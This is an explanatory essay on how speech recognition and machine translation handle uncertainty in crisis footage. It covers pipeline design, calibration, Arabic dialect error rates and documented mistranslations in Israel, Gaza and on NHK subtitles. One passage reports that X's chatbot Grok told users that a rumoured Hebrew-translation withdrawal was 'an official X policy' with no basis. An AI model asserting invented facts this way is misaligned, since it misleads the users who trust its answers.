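# Honest uncertainty in machine translation of contested crisis footage

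## What happens between the recording and the translated caption

People who film a war, a crackdown or a disaster mostly speak their own language, which many later viewers do not know. Speech recognition software transcribes the speech in the original language, and machine translation turns the transcript into English or another language. The result appears along the bottom of the video as a caption, which viewers take as a record of what the speaker said. The caption looks the same whether it is based on a clear voice and a common word or on half a second of noise and a word with two meanings. Whether viewers can tell these cases apart depends on how much information about the uncertainty is kept during transcription and translation.

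### One clip through the chain

In a hypothetical clip, a woman films from her balcony at night while a generator runs in the street. She calls down to someone, speaking fast in an Arabic dialect: "Don't go out, the drone is back, I think they hit the clinic." Her word for "drone" is *zenana*, slang that literally means "buzzing".

First, a speech detector marks the stretches of audio that contain a voice and drops the rest. This step is imprecise. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of microphones in assisted living, reports that three detectors classed 8.5%, 12.9% and 20.0% of the same real-life recordings as speech. If the detector drops a reply from across the street, no later step can recover it, and the caption shows no gap where the reply was. Passing on noise is no safer, since a recogniser may well transcribe it as words.

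The recogniser assigns probabilities to many possible transcripts and, in the simplest design, outputs only the most probable one. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADI 2026*, a report on a competition for Arabic dialect software, that the dialects have no standard spelling, so people legitimately write the same word in more than one way. This can split the probability of one meaning across several transcripts. Suppose the generator drowns out part of the woman's first words, and the recogniser gives 40% to a transcript meaning "go out", and 35% and 25% to two spellings of "don't go out". The warning is more likely, at 60%, but "go out" is the most probable single transcript, so the translation program receives "go out" without the 40% attached. Because that sentence is clean and simple, the program can assign its English version a probability close to 100%.

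The basic chain commits to a single transcript before translating, which Sperber and Paulik (2020) call an erroneous early decision in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*. The full calculation would take every possible transcript, multiply its probability by the probability of the translation given that transcript, and add up the results. There are far too many transcripts for that, so the basic chain uses only one term of the sum. Engineers have long been able to partly remedy this by passing on a list of the best transcripts or a lattice, which is a compact map of the alternatives. A chain that does neither discards the uncertainty about the transcript before translation begins.

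Dialect identification can run before speech recognition to route each utterance to a model built for the identified dialect. The program picks from a fixed list, so a speaker whose dialect is missing still gets a label from that list. The label alone does not show whether another dialect scored nearly as high.

Next, the translation program has to find an English word for *zenana*. Amnesty International's *Access and Inclusion* (2021) repeats a fellow investigator's warning that Google Translate turned it into "dungeon". "The dungeon is back" is at least odd enough to make a reader stop. Fluent mistakes are worse. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research and found that clumsy wording lowers readers' trust more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning can mislead them more.

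The translated text then has to fit the screen. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024), the report of a speech translation contest, gives limits of 42 characters a line and 21 characters a second, and describes shortening as preserving the main content and omitting accessory information if necessary. "Don't go out, the drone is back, I think they hit the clinic" has 60 characters. If the woman said it in two and a half seconds, the limit is 52. Cutting "I think" shortens the caption to exactly 52 characters, but presents her guess as fact.

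### One model from audio to English

A newer design replaces the chain with a single model that translates audio into English without needing a transcript in between. A transcript discards intonation, which can settle what a sentence means. Sperber and Paulik give the example "this is my niece, Lucy", which either introduces Lucy or addresses her; Japanese needs a different sentence for each. In the balcony clip, the rise or fall of the woman's voice might separate "they hit the clinic" from "did they hit the clinic?", but a program that works from unpunctuated text has no access to it. The single model does receive that evidence, though Sperber and Paulik caution that training on ordinary text translations may make the model less sensitive to intonation.

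The two designs are close in quality. In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) compared six speech-capable language models with 16 other systems, 12 of them chains. They found the chains most reliable overall, though the newest single models matched or beat them in some settings. Every model in that test had fewer than 32 billion parameters, and the languages were Chinese and seven European ones, so the results are weak evidence about dialectal Arabic. Later results lean towards single models. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports a quality score of 0.880 for a single model translating into English, compared with 0.861 and 0.852 for two chains. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which covers Nigerian languages, the best single models beat the chain, and the researchers attribute this to recognition errors that compound in translation.

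Uncertainty is easier to trace in a chain that transcribes speech before translating it than in a single model. The chain leaves a transcript, so someone who knows the language can compare it with the recording and find the step that went wrong, and a builder can read the probabilities at each step. A single model gives probabilities for its English words, but a low one does not show whether the problem lay in the sound, the dialect or the choice of English. Sometimes the output shows no sign of trouble. *HalluAudio* (2026) prints the answers of eleven audio models asked what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. Several produced a fluent sentence, such as "Thank you for watching!"; one correctly reported white noise, and another answered "I don't know".

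### Who reads the caption, and for what

Carpuat and colleagues cite estimates that machine translation had more than a billion users in 2021 and that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. They distinguish reading for the gist, which tolerates errors, from publishing a translation for others, which requires more accuracy. With crisis footage, the first use easily leads to the second, because a person who reads a caption for the gist can share it a minute later as fact.

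Platform viewers are the largest group and have the fewest ways to check a translation. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how YouTube, Meta and Prime Video transcribe, translate and re-voice videos without a human translator, for six million viewers a day. Meta has also added automatic bilingual captions to its Edits app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Edits app gets auto-translated bilingual captions*).

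Journalists use the translated text to decide what to pursue and, after review, what to print. First Draft's *Translating eyewitness media*, a guide for reporters, calls Google Translate the "first port of call" for a rough version, but warns that it can miss negations and reverse who did what to whom. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a review of 55 studies and articles by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, found that the tools save time even after human review, which most published material still needs. In survey figures the review cites, 65% of publishers were exploring AI translation, while 24% of audiences were interested in it. No study has established what accuracy is good enough. CNTI calls that a value judgment, and notes that a tool with 95% accuracy may still miss crucial nuances.

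Human rights investigators have more time and stricter rules. Amnesty International's *How to* (2020) recommends machine translation for approximate tasks, such as reading a checkpoint sign to work out where a video was filmed. It treats separately any translation that Amnesty quotes or uses as primary evidence. *Using LLMs for Large-scale Video Analysis* (Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for an archive of protest videos from Bangladesh, in which software picks out footage and people verify every finding.

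Militaries want translation so quickly that there is little time to review it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) traces the demand to a shortage of linguists. In 2016, Britain's three services together had fewer than 500 people with professional working proficiency in a foreign language. NATO introduced limited AI translation between English and French in 2023, and Simkins's *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps* (2025) reports on field tests with allies. The institute's essay accepts machine translation for low-stakes documents but rejects it for combat, partly because human correction, at up to three fixes a sentence, is too slow for a campaign. The essay advocates hiring linguists, and some of its evidence dates from the wars in Bosnia and Iraq. Its point about time does not depend on that evidence,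 because a unit that must act within minutes will act on the uncorrected translation.

Translated footage may eventually reach a court. *Using mobile phone footage as evidence in human rights investigations*, from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, describes the potential of such footage in war crimes trials and the difficulty of verifying it. A judge may also have to decide whether to admit the translation, and The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) mentions a case that depended on a machine translation of a police officer's question.

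All of these readers have a harder task when the footage is contested, meaning that the parties dispute what happened, who did it or what to call it. Often the people who could settle the dispute cannot speak. The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026) describes how Human Rights Watch investigated a deadly attack on a primary school in southern Iran while misinformation spread online and official restrictions made it dangerous for witnesses to talk. A caption can then become one of the few accounts available, and each side has a motive to prefer one reading of it.

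### Five sources of doubt

Some doubt comes from the recording itself. When a generator drowns out the syllable that separates "go out" from "don't go out", a native speaker with good headphones may do no better than the software. A second recording from another spot nearby might show which was said.

An unfamiliar dialect creates doubt about words that the speaker's neighbours would understand. Arabic dialects differ in sound, grammar and even the meanings of words, as First Draft's *How to get started investigating the Arabic-language internet* explains. Some of the largest collections of transcribed Arabic speech consist mainly of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news broadcasts, and a recogniser trained on them may replace the woman's local word with a standard one that sounds like it. Translation into English also removes the dialect, which First Draft recommends having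 native speakers analyse to debunk a video or work out where the people in it come from.

A clearly audible word may still have several senses, as *zenana* does. Translation into English can also add ambiguity. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives the example of Arabic, which has one word for the landing of a plane and another for a landing by boat. If the English caption reads "the landing has started", viewers can't tell which one the speaker specified.

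The recording also lacks some of the context a translator needs. The woman says "They hit the clinic" without identifying "they" because she and her listener already know who they are. A translation that replaces "they" with "the army" is more specific than the evidence. A translation that makes an unidentified combatant male by default is too, and according to the institute's essay, that could open an entirely wrong line of inquiry.

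A better recording would not settle how to translate names and terms that the parties dispute. Eron and colleagues explain that a model may label the same person a "protester" or a "rioter" depending on how its instructions describe the events. Two sides may also use different names for the same town. Amnesty International advises investigators to keep the names of people and places in the source language, ideally beside the translated form, because a name respelled in another script can become impossible to trace. This practice also lets readers check the translator's choice.

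Better software can reduce uncertainty about dialect, but it can do much less about a masked syllable or an unnamed "they", because the ambiguity is in the source.

### Confidence, calibration and honest uncertainty

Confidence is the probability a system gives, in numbers or words, that its output is correct. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the output is correct.

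If 70 of 100 captions are right, a system that gives every caption 95% confidence overstates its reliability by 25 percentage points. A system that gives every caption 70% is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because the reader cannot tell which 30 to distrust. A third system might give 90% to 60 of the captions, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. The total is still 70 and the system is also perfectly calibrated, but an editor with one interpreter and one hour can see which captions to check first.

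Honest uncertainty means telling the reader what is uncertain, why, and what else the speaker may have said, in a way that matches the system's real reliability. A flat 95% on every line fails that test, and so does the standing notice that automatic translations may contain errors. The notice is true of all 100 captions but, like the flat 70%, doesn't single out any of them.

A confidence figure that matches accuracy on one set of recordings may not match it on another. The dialect identifier that Sullivan and colleagues used as a baseline fell from 81% accuracy on familiar kinds of recording to 29% on new ones, so a confidence figure tuned on the first kind would be far too high on the second. Builders can't simply use the model's own estimate of its confidence instead, since Eron and colleagues warn that such self-assessment is not a reliable measure of accuracy. For a disputed name, an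 honest caption prints both names rather than a percentage, because "90% confident" would imply that the name is settled when the parties still dispute it.

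## Cases in which a confident translation misled its readers

Reporters have documented several cases in which people acted, or nearly acted, on an incorrect machine translation. Most involve written posts, intercepted calls or broadcast subtitles, so they are not exact parallels to the balcony clip. But the readers were in much the same position, with fluent text in a language they knew and little or no indication of which word to distrust.

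### A greeting that became a threat

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, the Israeli West Bank settlement where he worked. The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017) gives his Arabic caption as one word, *yusbihuhum*, meaning "good morning". According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

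The Israeli police learned of the post. The photograph made the false reading more believable because attackers had used bulldozers before. Officers arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, questioned him for several hours and released him when they realised the mistake. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and release. Accounts differ on what else the police confirmed. Haaretz reports that they confirmed the details, while Inquirer's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that they declined to confirm or deny Haaretz's version. The most damaging detail, that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, comes from Haaretz.

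The only reported sign on the screen that the translation might be wrong was a link inviting users to rate it. A reader mentioned the link in a comment on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log. Facebook apologised through an engineering manager, but the statement printed in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* did not explain the error.

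Commenters on Language Log tried to explain the mistranslation. One read the word as "may He make them spend the morning", short for a common spoken blessing, and found a dictionary that also lists a rare sense of the verb, "to attack by morning". Others thought the software had treated the word as a misspelling. Changing one letter gives "slaughter them", and dropping one gives a verb that can mean "hurt". Another commenter got "Become them" from Google Translate, which suggests that a second system didn't recognise the greeting either.

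The right warning depends on which explanation is correct. If the software had altered the spelling, the police needed to know that the translation was of a different word. If it had picked the rare sense, they needed the common one. A system with the greeting in its training data could have added the note "Possibly a dialect greeting, 'good morning to them'. The violent reading is rare." A system with no data on the word could at least have added "Unfamiliar word, meaning guessed. Ask an Arabic speaker."

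### One word for a payment and part of a weapon

The Israeli military transcribes and translates intercepted calls and messages, and can check the results against its targeting systems. *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025) describes this practice, based on internal documents and interviews with soldiers and company employees.

An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube is the same as the word for "payment". In one instance, the machine mistranslated the word into Hebrew, and the person verifying the translation initially missed the error. The AP wrote that it "could have added people speaking about payments to target lists". The officer happened to be present and spotted the mistake.

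The story includes neither the Arabic word nor the Hebrew sentence, and its only source for the example is one anonymous officer. He did not mention any warning on the translated text. The military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target, and that its tools have not sacrificed accuracy for speed. In this case, a person did review the text but at first missed the error. A reviewer has little reason to go back to the original audio when the Hebrew sentence reads well.

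A useful warning could have been as short as "This word also means 'payment'. Check what the callers are discussing." A developer could show that note every time the word appears, whatever probability the model gives to either meaning.

Later retellings of this story have dropped the doubt it expressed. On Democracy Now!, Heidy Khlaaf, an AI scientist whom the Associated Press had quoted in the original story, said that the system mistook "payment" for "payload" and "added people to a targeting list". OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), a machine-written summary in an incident monitor, goes further and says that faulty translations and misidentification led to the wrongful targeting of people, including high school students, which caused civilian casualties.

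In the original, the students' names were on an exam list that the system had attached to several people's profiles as incriminating evidence. The officer said he caught that mistake too, and the story does not attribute it to translation. The story also describes an airstrike in Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother. A source called the strike a mistake, but the story does not link it to a translation. The officer also said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong machine translations. The agency's shorter version, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), includes that remark and OpenAI's acknowledgement that its Whisper model can make up text, but omits the payment example. Neither version reports what happened to anyone as a result of those mistakes. Changing "could have added" to "added" is the same error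 as cutting "I think" from the woman's sentence about the clinic.

### Slang, and reports without a label

Two former senior Israeli military leaders told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found some AI systems for processing Arabic to be inaccurate, and that they got key slang words and phrases wrong. The newspaper also cites two people who said an audit found one language tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. It gives no examples of mistranslated phrases and no error rate, so outsiders cannot compare the original words with the software's output.

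It does give one example of a word with a hidden meaning. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, "watermelon", as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. "Watermelon" is a correct translation in both. A warning that the word may be code would always be true but would rarely help, as a person familiar with the system recognised: "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" Readers would need details from the rest of the call, for example that the speakers were arranging to bury the watermelon.

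In this case, senior commanders received daily intelligence reports on potential targets. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the commanders' reports did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, and he was not sure that even the person preparing the report knew the difference. If a translator or a program had noted a doubt about a slang word, the commanders could not have known which findings it affected.

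A label on the finding itself would have addressed this: "Machine translation from Arabic. Contains slang. No Arabic speaker has checked it." An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from these systems, but that is a weak safeguard if the officer cannot see what needs checking. Three of the newspaper's sources also said that Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division, had cut Arabic language specialists, the people best able to check, as it reorganised around engineers.

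### A disputed name on Japanese television

On 10 February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, carried an English-language report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China also claims, but some of the Chinese subtitles used China's name for them. The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) quotes "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands".

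The source was studio English, without street noise or an unfamiliar dialect. Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) explains that the system made English subtitles from the audio and then automatically translated those into ten versions. Diaoyu is the usual name in mainland Chinese text, so the model may well have given it a high probability, in which case a confidence score would not have flagged it.

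No report identifies a viewer who drew a false conclusion from the subtitles. They harmed NHK instead, because using one side's name for the islands can look like taking that side. NHK was already sensitive about the subject. The Japan Times (2024) reported that NHK's president had apologised the previous August after a contracted newscaster said on its Chinese-language news that the islands were Chinese territory. A person made that statement, so removing the software would not remove the risk.

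NHK did display a warning, which Yahoo News Japan's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025) quotes as "This is an automatic translation" and "The translation may not be complete." A Chinese reader could not tell from either sentence that the newsreader had used a different name. An employee noticed the error, and staff who checked the preceding days found similar ones.

Printing both names, as in "Senkaku Islands (called Diaoyu in China)", would have been enough. NHK could have enforced this with a short list of disputed names, without estimating any probabilities. Instead it responded to one name in one language by ending the service in all nine the same day, calling the translations unstable. This also ended the Ukrainian subtitles, which NHK had introduced in March 2022 (ABU, *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles*, 2022).

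### Posts and videos from the war in Gaza

The closest parallels to the balcony clip are the Arabic and Hebrew videos that users of X (formerly Twitter) ran through automated captioning and dubbing tools during the war that began in October 2023.

In one video, a released Palestinian prisoner chants "We are Mohammad Deif's men", naming the head of Hamas's military wing. The dubbing tool EzDubs translated this as "And we returned to Muhammad", and the captioning tool TranslateMom as "And we will return to Muhammad". In another video, a released Palestinian woman says she goes every day to the Netzarim Corridor, a zone Israel had set up in the Gaza Strip. TranslateMom gave the place as "AL-Tarim", and EzDubs translated her as saying she goes "to this bed". Anyone relying on these versions would miss whom the prisoner was praising and where the woman said she went.

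The translated lines contain no mark of doubt. Comparing the two tools would have exposed the second error, where one gave a bed and the other a place called AL-Tarim, but not the first, because both reduced the name to "Muhammad". For both videos, the most useful note is "[name unclear]", placed where the name occurs so that a viewer can replay those two seconds.

X's built-in translation of written posts, which Google supplied, mistranslated an Arabic post quoting a recording of a 15-year-old Palestinian girl. She said, "Uncle, they are shooting at us," but the English version read, "Uncle, they beat us up." The English sentence is natural and still describes violence, so a reader has no reason to question it, and someone searching for evidence of gunfire would pass over it. The system needed to include the alternative reading, "or 'they are shooting at us'".

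A Hebrew post by Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, referred to *Otef Aza*, the "Gaza Envelope", a region of Israel that borders Gaza. Google translated the name as "Gaza Strip", which made it look as though he was calling for the colonisation of Gaza in the middle of the war. Readers were still angry after Google corrected the translation. A note giving the Hebrew place name and saying that it refers to land on the Israeli side would have had to appear with the first version, because a correction does not change the screenshots people have already shared.

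Another post, by the national security minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, called a man who had just died by his nickname, *Kushi*, a colloquial Hebrew word for a dark-skinned person of African descent. The tool first translated the nickname as a racial slur. A few hours later the translation read "Kushi", though the same tool still gave "negro" for the word in another post, which suggests that someone had changed this one translation by hand. The first version attributed a slur to the minister, and the second omitted the nickname's reference to skin colour. English readers needed to know both that this was the man's nickname and what it means.

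In a November 2023 video, the Israeli military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, pointed to a handwritten Arabic sheet in Gaza's Rantisi children's hospital and said it was a guard list on which "every terrorist writes his name". The sheet was a calendar, and the words were the days of the week. The military later blamed a translation error but did not disclose what tool, if any, was responsible.

A later test with Google Translate's camera feature got 38 of the calendar's 55 Arabic words right. Some of the 17 errors looked like names, such as "Al-Hamid" for one Thursday and "Al-Ahmad" for one Sunday. Even so, output with 38 correct days of the week would more likely have revealed the mistaken reading of the calendar as a guard list than caused it. The test is more useful for showing what a translation program could disclose about its uncertainty. Other Thursdays on the same sheet came out as "praiseworthy"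 and "praise", and a program that detected it was reading one repeated word in several ways could have reported that it couldn't read the handwriting reliably.

### The apparent withdrawal of Hebrew translation on X

In November 2025 a rumour spread that X had stopped translating Hebrew. The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X* traces it to a post advertising a pop group's new single, which listed the song's composers and the band's members. Someone tried to translate the post, got a message that Hebrew was not supported, and shared a screenshot, claiming that X had removed Hebrew translation because of calls for genocide.

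Users then asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, which answered that X had disabled Hebrew translation because inaccurate translations were spreading inflammatory content. When Israel Hayom asked it directly for *The strange case of X and Hebrew policy*, Grok called this "an official X policy". Many users took that as confirmation, but X had made no official comment. Israel Hayom cautioned that Grok does not officially represent X and might be hallucinating, and that Hebrew posts still seemed to have the translation option.

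Two accounts of what happened differ. al-bab's *How X got into a muddle over 'inflammatory' posts in Hebrew* describes several days in which some Hebrew posts would translate and others would not, followed by a return to normal, and largely accepts that X had been filtering posts. The Forward says there was no withdrawal. It attributes the message in the screenshot to the iPhone's own translation tool, which probably failed on the mixture of Hebrew and English letters. That explains the screenshot without a secret policy, though it may not explain every post that al-bab's readers found blocked. Whichever account is right, Grok is the only source for the stated reason.

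Grok's supporting evidence was also weak. When al-bab asked for a Hebrew post that sounds more incendiary in English, Grok gave a sports fan's "We slaughtered them in the game". As al-bab pointed out, English speakers use the same figure of speech.

The failure here was in how the tool abstained, meaning how it left a post untranslated and said so. The message gave no reason, so people supplied their own. A better message would have been, "This tool could not process a post that mixes Hebrew and English letters. This is not a judgment on its content." An honest answer from Grok would have been that it had no information from X about the matter. There was also no public explanation in early 2024, when EzDubs disappeared from X for several months and came back without Hebrew.

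### A recording whose dialect was in dispute

After the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, the Israeli military released a recording that it presented as an intercepted call between two Hamas operatives. Machine translation played no part in the argument over the recording. According to IBTimes UK's *Hamas Operatives Discuss Hospital Strike In IDF Recording*, the men begin by discussing missile fragments that come from a local source and not from Israel. Firstpost's *‘Shot from cemetery on Israel, but rocket misfired, fell on us’* (2023) takes its headline from the English version of the call.

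Israel Hayom's *The smoking gun* (2023) presented the recording as proof that Hamas and Islamic Jihad, the smaller armed group whose rocket Israel blamed, had misled the world. The clip was viewed more than 20 million times on X, according to Soch Fact Check. Hamas called it an obvious fabrication. Two independent Arab journalists also did not find it credible because of its "language, accent, dialect, syntax and tone", according to the British programme's report quoted in Mediaite's *Channel 4 Reporter Challenges ‘Confusing’ Gaza Blast Claims*.

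An English reader cannot assess that objection from even accurate subtitles, because translation removes the accent and dialect. It can also remove small differences in wording. In The New Arab's *Gaza Baptist Hospital massacre*, a commentator named Shehada objects that the men say *al-Jihad al-Islami*, "Islamic Jihad", whereas people in Gaza just say *al-Jihad*. A translator aiming for clear English might write "Islamic Jihad" for either, which would hide the difference from the reader.

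These objections are the impressions of a few listeners, two of them unnamed, and they do not prove that the recording was forged. The recording, genuine or not, would not by itself establish what exploded. In *Bellingcat's analyst*, Skalický interviewed Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, who could confirm a crater at that stage but not whether a rocket had made it. Software would not have resolved the dispute about the dialect either, given how badly the identifier in the NADI competition did on unfamiliar kinds of recording.

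The subtitles could have stated where the claims came from: "Speakers identified by the Israeli military. Some Arabic speakers dispute that the accent and dialect fit." If they had also kept the group's Arabic name, readers could have asked someone from Gaza about Shehada's point.

### Why the cases do not give an error rate

The number of published cases depends on how many translations people read, what share are seriously wrong, and what share of those errors someone notices and reports. We therefore can't work out how often translations are seriously wrong from the number of published cases alone. If a million translations led to one published case, it could be that one translation in a thousand was seriously wrong and one in a thousand of those errors came to light, or that one in ten was seriously wrong and only one in 100,000 of those errors came to light.

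Translation errors come to light when they are offensive or alarming, or when someone who knows the language happens to see them. An officer was in the room by chance, an NHK employee was watching the subtitles, and Arabic speakers saw the calendar on the news. An error like the girl's "they beat us up" is the most likely to go unnoticed, because it reads naturally in English. Correct captions also go unreported.

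Collections of cases add further selection bias. The Professional Interpreter set out to list the scariest stories, and its list includes the Facebook arrest, the NHK subtitles and two American police searches conducted through Google Translate. The same event can also appear many times. Newspapers around the world picked up Haaretz's report of the Facebook arrest, but their articles all describe one error, made by a system that Facebook was running in 2017.

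The cases also don't show which languages are translated worst. Most involve Arabic or Hebrew, partly because so many reporters and bilingual users were following that conflict. A language with few speakers online might have a higher error rate even if none of its errors became widely known.

Writing the right warning is also easy once someone has found the mistake. A system that flagged the second meaning of "payment" would also flag many words that no reader had misunderstood, and counting those requires testing the system on ordinary recordings.

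## How often systems err on dialect, noise and silence

Researchers who run recognisers on ordinary recordings mostly report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. "Don't go out, the drone is back, I think they hit the clinic" has 13 words. Dropping "don't" is only one error, a rate of 7.7%, but it reverses the warning. A transcript that reads "Don't go out, a drone is back, I think they've hit a clinic" preserves the warning, yet its three wrong words give it a rate of 23%.

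The word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words. If a man shouts "Get inside" and the transcript reads "Thank you very much for watching this video", two words are wrong and six are extra. That is eight errors for two spoken words, or 400%. The rate is undefined for silence, because there are no spoken words to divide by, so researchers instead count the silent clips for which the recogniser produces text.

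Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so the error rate also counts some legitimate spellings as errors. The figures below therefore somewhat overstate how often systems err, but the worst results would still be poor after correcting for this.

### One dialect, several error rates

Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison. They brought 31 sets of recordings into one format, called Arab Voices, and ran 14 openly available models on about an hour of test speech per dialect, without first training them on it. The table gives word error rates for the varieties most relevant to recent conflicts, with medians calculated from the 14 results.

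| Variety | Best model | Median | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 10.2% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan, Palestinians) | 23.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| Yemeni, Ta'izz and Aden | 28.8% | 45.6% | 125.2% |
| Yemeni, Sanaa | 34.6% | 50.4% | 188.3% |
| Sudanese | 36.0% | 46.5% | 74.8% |
| Gulf | 53.7% | 80.9% | 213.9% |
| Iraqi, main variety | 71.2% | 86.6% | 271.3% |
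| Iraqi, northern | 75.5% | 91.1% | 367.7% |

All the figures above 100% in the last column come from one version of Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recogniser, which sometimes keeps generating text when it should stop. Even the best model made about seven errors for every ten words of Iraqi Arabic, too many for any translation program to repair.

The table does not separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the recording, so it does not show that Iraqi is three times as hard as Levantine. Most of the Iraqi and Gulf speech in Arab Voices comes from telephone conversations in strong dialect, while the Yemeni conversations are much closer to Standard Arabic.

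In a second test, *Almieyar*, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) recorded native speakers of 17 dialects describing pictures. This gave them about 50 minutes of speech per dialect that no model could have been trained on. Whisper large-v3, which was tested in both studies, had error rates of 120% and 135% on the two Iraqi varieties in Arab Voices, but 47.5% on the picture descriptions, which group Iraqi with the Arabic of Khuzestan in Iran. On Levantine, its error rate was higher on the picture descriptions, at 53.5% compared with 32.5% in Arab Voices. Iraqi therefore has no single error rate, and a supplier who quotes one should also say what kind of recording it comes from.

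The best system in that test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, got 34.9% of words wrong overall, 28.3% on the Iraqi group and 30.6% on Sudanese. It did worst on Egyptian, at 49.7%, although that is one of the dialects with the most training data. The test had so little speech per dialect that a few speakers can change a dialect's result substantially. The character error rate, which counts letters instead of words, was 16.5% overall, so many of the wrong words were partly right.

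*Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from a company that tested its own commercial recogniser against 11 others in October 2026 on 120 hours of speech. The services from Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Google and OpenAI got 7% to 8% of words wrong in Standard Arabic, 20% to 27% in Syrian and 23% to 32% in Lebanese. These services are clearly better on dialect than the older open models, but they still make at least three times as many errors in Lebanese as in Standard Arabic.

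A single overall score hides differences between dialects. Microsoft's error rate was as low as 13.5% because Standard Arabic makes up over 40% of the test. Some of the counted errors are also harmless, such as writing a number in digits where the reference transcript has a word. The company's recogniser led Microsoft's by 1.83 points overall, but by only 0.74 when clips with digits, number words or Latin script were left out. It did worse than Microsoft's on Lebanese, mostly because it wrote Lebanese words in their Standard Arabic forms and transcribed less literally. Such a transcript may translate well enough, but it hides the speaker's dialect.

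Models can sometimes answer questions about speech that they cannot transcribe word for word. On *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding, Google's Gemini-3-flash scored 98.0% on Iraqi Arabic, where open models struggled to reach 60%. This suggests that the model can get the gist, but does not show that it would catch a word like "don't". Among open systems on the same test, a chain of Whisper and a language model averaged 62.1% on Arabic dialects, against 52.1% for the best single model, which complicates the case for single models over chains.

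Speech recognition is so poor for some languages that the dialect hardly matters. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The character error rate was about 1% for Spanish and 7.5% for the typical language, but 88% for Burmese, 144% for Somali and 181% for Amharic. Captions based on this model's transcripts in those last three languages are close to worthless, and the honest output is a note that the software could not transcribe the speech.

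### Translation of written dialect

Translation can introduce errors even when the transcript is correct. El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues (2026), in *Alexandria*, produced 107,000 lines of dialogue in the dialects of 13 Arab countries, on subjects such as health care and farming, and used them to test 24 language models. The models did best on Egyptian and Levantine and worst on the North African dialects, with Mauritanian last. They were consistently better at translating from dialect into English, the direction used for captions, than from English into dialect.

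The clearest scores for individual dialects are for translation into dialect, which is the less useful direction. The model Command A scored about 29 out of 100 for Egyptian and Saudi, 20.5 for Yemeni and 20 for Moroccan. The scale measures overlap with a human translation, so a correct sentence in different words loses points, and the ranking is more informative than the scores. Results also varied within countries, for example between urban and rural Palestinian speech, so "Palestinian" is a rather coarse label for a builder to rely on. Letting a model reason before translating generally didn't help and often lowered the score.

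This dataset is probably easier to translate than crisis footage, for two reasons. The dialect is typed, so there are no misheard words. Also, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the dialogues in English before people translated them into dialect. A model translating them back into English is scored on how closely it matches Gemini's wording, which may help explain why Gemini models scored highest.

### Why recognisers write sentences over silence

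Most research on invented speech concerns Whisper. It is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of it a month, eight times as many as for its nearest open rival.

One part of Whisper converts the sound into numbers. A second part writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on both the sound and the words already written. When the sound contains no clear speech, the second part relies on what usually comes next in a transcript. To produce nothing, it has to stop before writing any words, and its training included few examples of that.

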